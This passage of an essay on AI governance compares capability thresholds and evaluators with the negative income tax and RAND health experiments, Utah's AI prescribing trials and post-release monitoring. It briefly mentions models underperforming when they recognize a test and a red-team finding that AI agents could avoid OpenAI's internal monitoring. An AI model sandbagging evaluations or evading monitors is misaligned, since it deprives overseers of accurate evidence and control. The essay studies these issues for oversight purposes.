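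The essay also gives the example of GPT-4, whose training data accidentally included questions from several standard tests. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, which could lead a developer to add safeguards too early. A model that performs worse when it recognizes a test looks less dangerous than it is, which is a more serious error for a capability threshold.

The essay recommends several separate measures instead of one combined score, and a sunset clause for each major set of tests, so that the tests expire unless someone shows that they still track the danger. It treats the decay of tests as inevitable. Published questions probably do decay, but an uplift trial with new volunteers should last longer, since no developer can train a model on the answers. Expiry dates would also address a weakness in Anthropic's approach. The company can replace its tests whenever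 it likes, which keeps them current but gives outsiders no fixed standard to hold it to. If someone outside the company decided whether to renew a test, the company couldn't quietly drop one because it disliked the result.

### The parallel with PPBS

PPBS had similar trouble with its proxy measures. A threshold defined by a phrase like "significant help" leaves the hardest judgment open, as did RAND's missile formulas, which each favored a different weapon. The organization with the most at stake also supplies the figures. The Bureau of Reclamation estimated the output of the dam it wanted to build, just as AI companies test the models they want to sell. When federal agencies could not produce the analysis that PPBS required, the Budget Bureau asked them for less. Anthropic similarly reduced what it required of itself in 2026.

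Capability thresholds require less of measurement than PPBS did in one respect. PPBS required measures every year to compare many programs, but a developer only needs to know whether a model is above or below a line. In 2023 even crude tests were good enough, because models were far below the important thresholds. Precision matters only when a model gets close to a threshold, which is also when the developer has the most to lose from a high score. Tests of AI can also fail because the model recognizes the test and underperforms, which could not happen when RAND timed fire engines with stopwatches.

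Anthropic has suggested adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. These would suit the available evidence better, because a company loses much less by adding a filter too early than by stopping development by mistake. A company could then act on an ambiguous trial without determining whether the model was dangerous. It would still need some other basis for deciding to stop, since no current test is precise enough to settle whether a model is dangerous when the company wants to continue.

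## What did civilian policy develop instead, and could AI governance use it?

A developer that uses capability thresholds has to judge how dangerous a model is before the public uses it. Under PPBS, agencies similarly had to forecast which programs would work best. While they were still writing those forecasts, some economists began testing a policy instead. They applied it to a few thousand families, withheld it from others chosen at random, and compared the results.

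### The negative income tax experiments

A negative income tax guarantees every family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. Suppose the guarantee is $10,000 a year and the tax rate is 50 percent. A family that earns $8,000 loses half of that from its payment, so it receives $6,000 and has $14,000 in all. Payments stop when earnings reach $20,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.5). Many economists wanted such a plan to replace the existing mixture of welfare programs, but members of Congress feared that people would stop working. The federal government paid for four experiments to find out:

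| Place | Years | Families | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Poor couples in declining cities |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Mostly couples |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | Black families, 59 percent headed by single mothers |
| Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | Couples and single mothers |

According to Munnell in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the New Jersey experiment was the first large test of a policy by random assignment. Because families were chosen at random to receive payments, those who received them and those who didn't should have been similar at the start, so the payments probably caused later differences between the two groups.

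The economist Gary Burtless calculated that husbands worked about 7 percent fewer hours on average, and wives and single mothers about 17 percent fewer. Even these reductions made the plan expensive. In Seattle and Denver, couples received about $2,700 a year more than similar families got from ordinary benefits, but they reported earning about $1,800 less. The government therefore spent $3 for every $1 it added to their reported income.

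These figures are less reliable than they look. Families who received payments had a reason to hide some of their earnings. When researchers checked unemployment insurance records, the fall in earnings disappeared in Gary, and nearly all of the fall in wives' earnings disappeared in Seattle and Denver. The experiments' short length probably had the opposite effect, making the reduction in work look smaller, since people need time to change how they work and a temporary payment is worth less than a permanent one. Husbands in the Seattle-Denver experiment for five years cut their hours by up to 13 percent, about twice as much as those in it for three.

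Economists are still revising the results. Riddell and Riddell (2024) found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. In Denver, and in a Canadian experiment in Manitoba, they found that single mothers already on welfare worked more under the new plan. In a related paper, W. Craig Riddell reports reductions in work in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba that are much larger than the usual figures. Both results can be true, because ordinary welfare gave single mothers even less reason to work than the new plan did.

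Most of the research concerned hours of work. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) objects that a change in hours was only a possible side effect, and that how much the payments improved poor people's lives mattered more. The economist Robert Solow, whose view Munnell reports, gave a good reason for studying hours. A country may want a policy for moral reasons but fear that it will be ruinously expensive, and an experiment can test that fear. He thought the reduction in work was real but far too small to threaten the national labor supply.

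The experiment's results did little to change the law. In 1970, while Congress was debating President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed income, antipoverty officials released early figures from New Jersey suggesting that people had not worked less. Congress rejected the plan anyway. Dennis Coyle and Aaron Wildavsky concluded that the experiment had hardly mattered, because the two sides disagreed about what the government owed poor people and what it could require of them. Robert Reischauer, another participant at the conference that Munnell describes, thought the later results influenced the design of President Carter's welfare plan but not public opinion of it.

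### RAND's Health Insurance Experiment

RAND used the same method to study whether people should pay for part of their medical care. It enrolled 2,750 families at six sites and randomly assigned them to insurance plans for three to five years. Some families received free care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of their bills, up to an annual limit of $1,000 or a set share of their income, whichever was lower. Another group received free care from a health maintenance organization, which provides care to its members for a fixed fee.

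Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006) report in *The Health Insurance Experiment* that families who paid 25 percent of their bills spent 20 percent less than those with free care, and families who paid 95 percent spent about 30 percent less. But the families who paid cut useful and useless care alike. In a given year, 28 percent of adults with free care sought treatment for an acute condition that doctors can treat very effectively, compared with 19 percent of those who had to pay. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the share was also about a third lower among those who had to pay, at 7 percent compared with 11 percent.

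For most people, using less care did no measurable harm, but the poorest and sickest 6 percent did better with free care on four of 30 conditions. Chance could produce one or two such differences among 30 comparisons, but the most important finding, that poor patients with high blood pressure controlled it better when care was free, is easy to believe. RAND projected that this would reduce deaths among people with high blood pressure by about 10 percent. An analyst who looked only at the average patient would have missed this benefit.

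RAND published its data, so others could check the work. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, reproduced the results almost perfectly. Using their own method, they found that spending was 39 percent lower under the plan that charged patients 95 percent of costs up to a limit than with free care. They also warned against the experiment's most famous figure, which implies that a 10 percent rise in the price patients pay reduces spending by 2 percent. About a third of the people with a spending limit reached it during the year, after which their care was free, so no single price describes what they faced.

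The experiment cost about $295 million in 2011 dollars and ended in 1982, long after the debate about free national health care that had prompted it. It remained useful because governments and insurers kept returning to the same question.

### Wildavsky's remedies

Instead of PPBS, Wildavsky proposed that analysts study a few questions that officials were about to decide, and that each party to a dispute have its own analysts. Concentrating on those questions would have spared agencies from writing memoranda that nobody read. Rival analyses would have made it harder for one office to settle a matter by choosing the assumptions.

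The income experiments provide some evidence on rival analyses of the same results. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) contrasts two readings of the New Jersey data. The federal health department called the changes in how much people worked "generally quite small", while John Cogan of RAND concluded nearly the opposite.

A dispute about whether a negative income tax broke up marriages was more productive. In 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that reports of more separations in the Seattle and Denver experiment had made him question his support for the policy. The researchers put the increase at 40 to 60 percent. Glen Cain reproduced this result with their data and model, but when he left out childless couples and used all five years of the experiment, he found only small and inconsistent effects. Nancy Tuma, one of the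 original researchers, replied that his estimates were still large enough to matter and that his groups were too small to give clear results. They never agreed, but readers could see which choices made their conclusions differ. They argued at a conference eight years after Moynihan spoke, too late to inform that debate.

Rival analysts need access to the same data. Cain and Tuma had it, and so did everyone who later studied RAND's insurance plans. Outside researchers can rarely get comparable data from an AI company.

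### Utah's prescribing trials

Utah is testing AI in medicine in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign "mitigation agreements" that exempt a company from certain rules (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In January 2026 the state announced a one-year trial of a Doctronic system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In October it approved a one-year trial of a Nolla Health system that can issue new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

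Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how physicians gradually do less checking in the acne trial:

| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 101–500 | The system's decisions, after it has made them |
| After 500 | A weekly sample |

As with a clean red-team result, a run of 100 patients without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 3 percent, and a run of 500 would rule out only those above about 0.6 percent. At a rate of 0.6 percent, the system would still make 600 mistakes if it treated 100,000 people. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it is much less acceptable for the psychiatric drugs that Doctronic's system can renew.

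Descriptions of the checks in the Doctronic trial differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10 percent at random. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a check of the first 250 patients as they apply and the next 1,000 afterward. Counting by drug class is safer, because hundreds of correct renewals of a common blood-pressure drug are little evidence that the system will renew an antidepressant correctly.

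Physician groups object to the whole idea. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". The association's members have an interest in keeping the work, but accountability is a fair concern in a trial that waives the usual rules. The system can refer patients to a doctor, as it did when an Axios reporter asked it to renew a drug that was normally eligible.

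Utah's method suits errors that a professional can recognize and correct. Its main limitation is that physicians compare the system's decisions with their own, whereas RAND compared patients' health. To learn whether patients do better, the state would need to compare them with a similar group who see a doctor in the usual way. It would also have to count people who go untreated because they can't get an appointment, since helping them is much of the reason for using AI.

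### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR access much like that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

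There is already some evidence that close access works. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. An outsider with access only to the finished product could not have discovered that gap.

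METR's staff have less formal power than bank examiners. Examiners keep most of their findings secret, but they work for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. METR's staff work at the company's invitation and can't order anything, so their influence comes mainly from what they publish. A redaction therefore weakens them more than it would weaken an examiner. Even a narrow redaction can remove the best evidence, as Anthropic's did in METR's October assessment.

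Official power would not be enough either, since examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. People who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, so rotating them and letting a second organization see the same evidence would help.

### Monitoring after release

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in March 2026 that monitoring of AI systems after release was underdeveloped. According to Issues in Science and Technology, NIST found that developers and evaluators put far more resources into testing before release, and that people who monitor systems in use still lack proven methods and even common terms. NIST divided monitoring into six kinds: whether the system does its task, whether it runs reliably, how people use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies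 with the law, and how it affects society. A benefits agency, for example, might find that its chatbot runs reliably but that eligible people misunderstand its answers.

Medicine provides the best case for incident reporting. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how reports to a federal database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation. Health officials then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Clinical trials are usually too small to detect such rare effects.

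Reports of harm are useful only if someone can compare them with the number of cases expected anyway. Suppose two million people use a medical chatbot, and 20 of them would ordinarily have a dangerous drug reaction each month. If doctors report 60 reactions among users in a month, investigators have good reason to look at the chatbot. But if nobody records which patients used it, or how many people did, investigators can't tell whether 60 reports is unusually high. Vaccine officials know roughly how many doses people have received, but AI companies usually don't share detailed usage figures.

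The European Union's AI Act requires incident reports and continued monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, and the American state laws require reports of the most serious incidents. These reports will not reveal harm that nobody notices, such as the benefits chatbot's wrong advice, and near misses may go unreported.

### When a failure could be catastrophic

The main objection to this is that learning from mistakes is unacceptable if the first mistake could kill thousands of people. Koyejo makes a milder version of the point in *Compass and certificate*. A company can try a product on its own staff and fix what goes wrong, but a regulator can't experiment that way, so it needs strong evidence before release or a way to keep the release controlled and reversible.

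A staged trial is particularly bad at finding rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to make a biological weapon. A trial with 500 users would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including even one such person, but a product with 100 million users would have about 1,000 of them. The trial would almost certainly end without an incident, and that would be almost no evidence that the wider release was safe. Limiting a model to vetted users can still be a good safeguard, but only while the limit lasts, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

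The other difficulty is that experiments take a long time. The Seattle-Denver experiment took eleven years, and even Anthropic's much shorter trial of biological uplift ended after more powerful models had appeared. Such delays are a serious problem for measuring how dangerous a particular model is, but a less serious one for studying people, who change more slowly. RAND's findings on what patients do when care costs more outlasted the medicine of the 1970s. Similarly, an experiment on whether doctors notice an AI system's mistakes could remain useful after the system is obsolete.

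Comparisons may also last longer than exact figures. Koyejo cites researchers who built a new version of a standard image-recognition test in 2019. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, but their ranking hardly changed. A trial of two safeguards might likewise show which is better even if both later become less effective, though developers who train for a test can change the ranking too.

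Staged trials also need a rule for updates. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, physicians would have to decide whether to start counting again. The US Food and Drug Administration faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. It requires a plan, agreed in advance, that states which changes the company may make and how it will test them.

The methods therefore suit different risks:

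| Method | Suitable AI risks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | Gradual effects on many people, such as on learning or mental health | Rare disasters and urgent decisions |
| Staged trial | Errors that staff can spot and correct, as in prescribing or benefits advice | Misuse by a few people |
| Evaluators inside companies | Dangers before release, such as weak internal monitoring or runaway research | Harm that appears only in ordinary use |
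| Monitoring and incident reports | Frequent harms, rare side effects and near misses | A catastrophic first failure |
| Rival analyses | Disputed judgments, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold | Evidence that only the company can see |

A developer can learn from most cyberattacks, because they do limited damage and leave evidence, but an attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people before anyone corrected the fault. The developer therefore needs to combine learning from incidents with precautions against the worst ones. It could first give a new model to security teams that defend such systems, let outside evaluators watch how they use it, and widen access in steps. These steps would only delay the release unless the developer decided beforehand which incidents would stop it and who, apart from its own managers, could enforce that decision.
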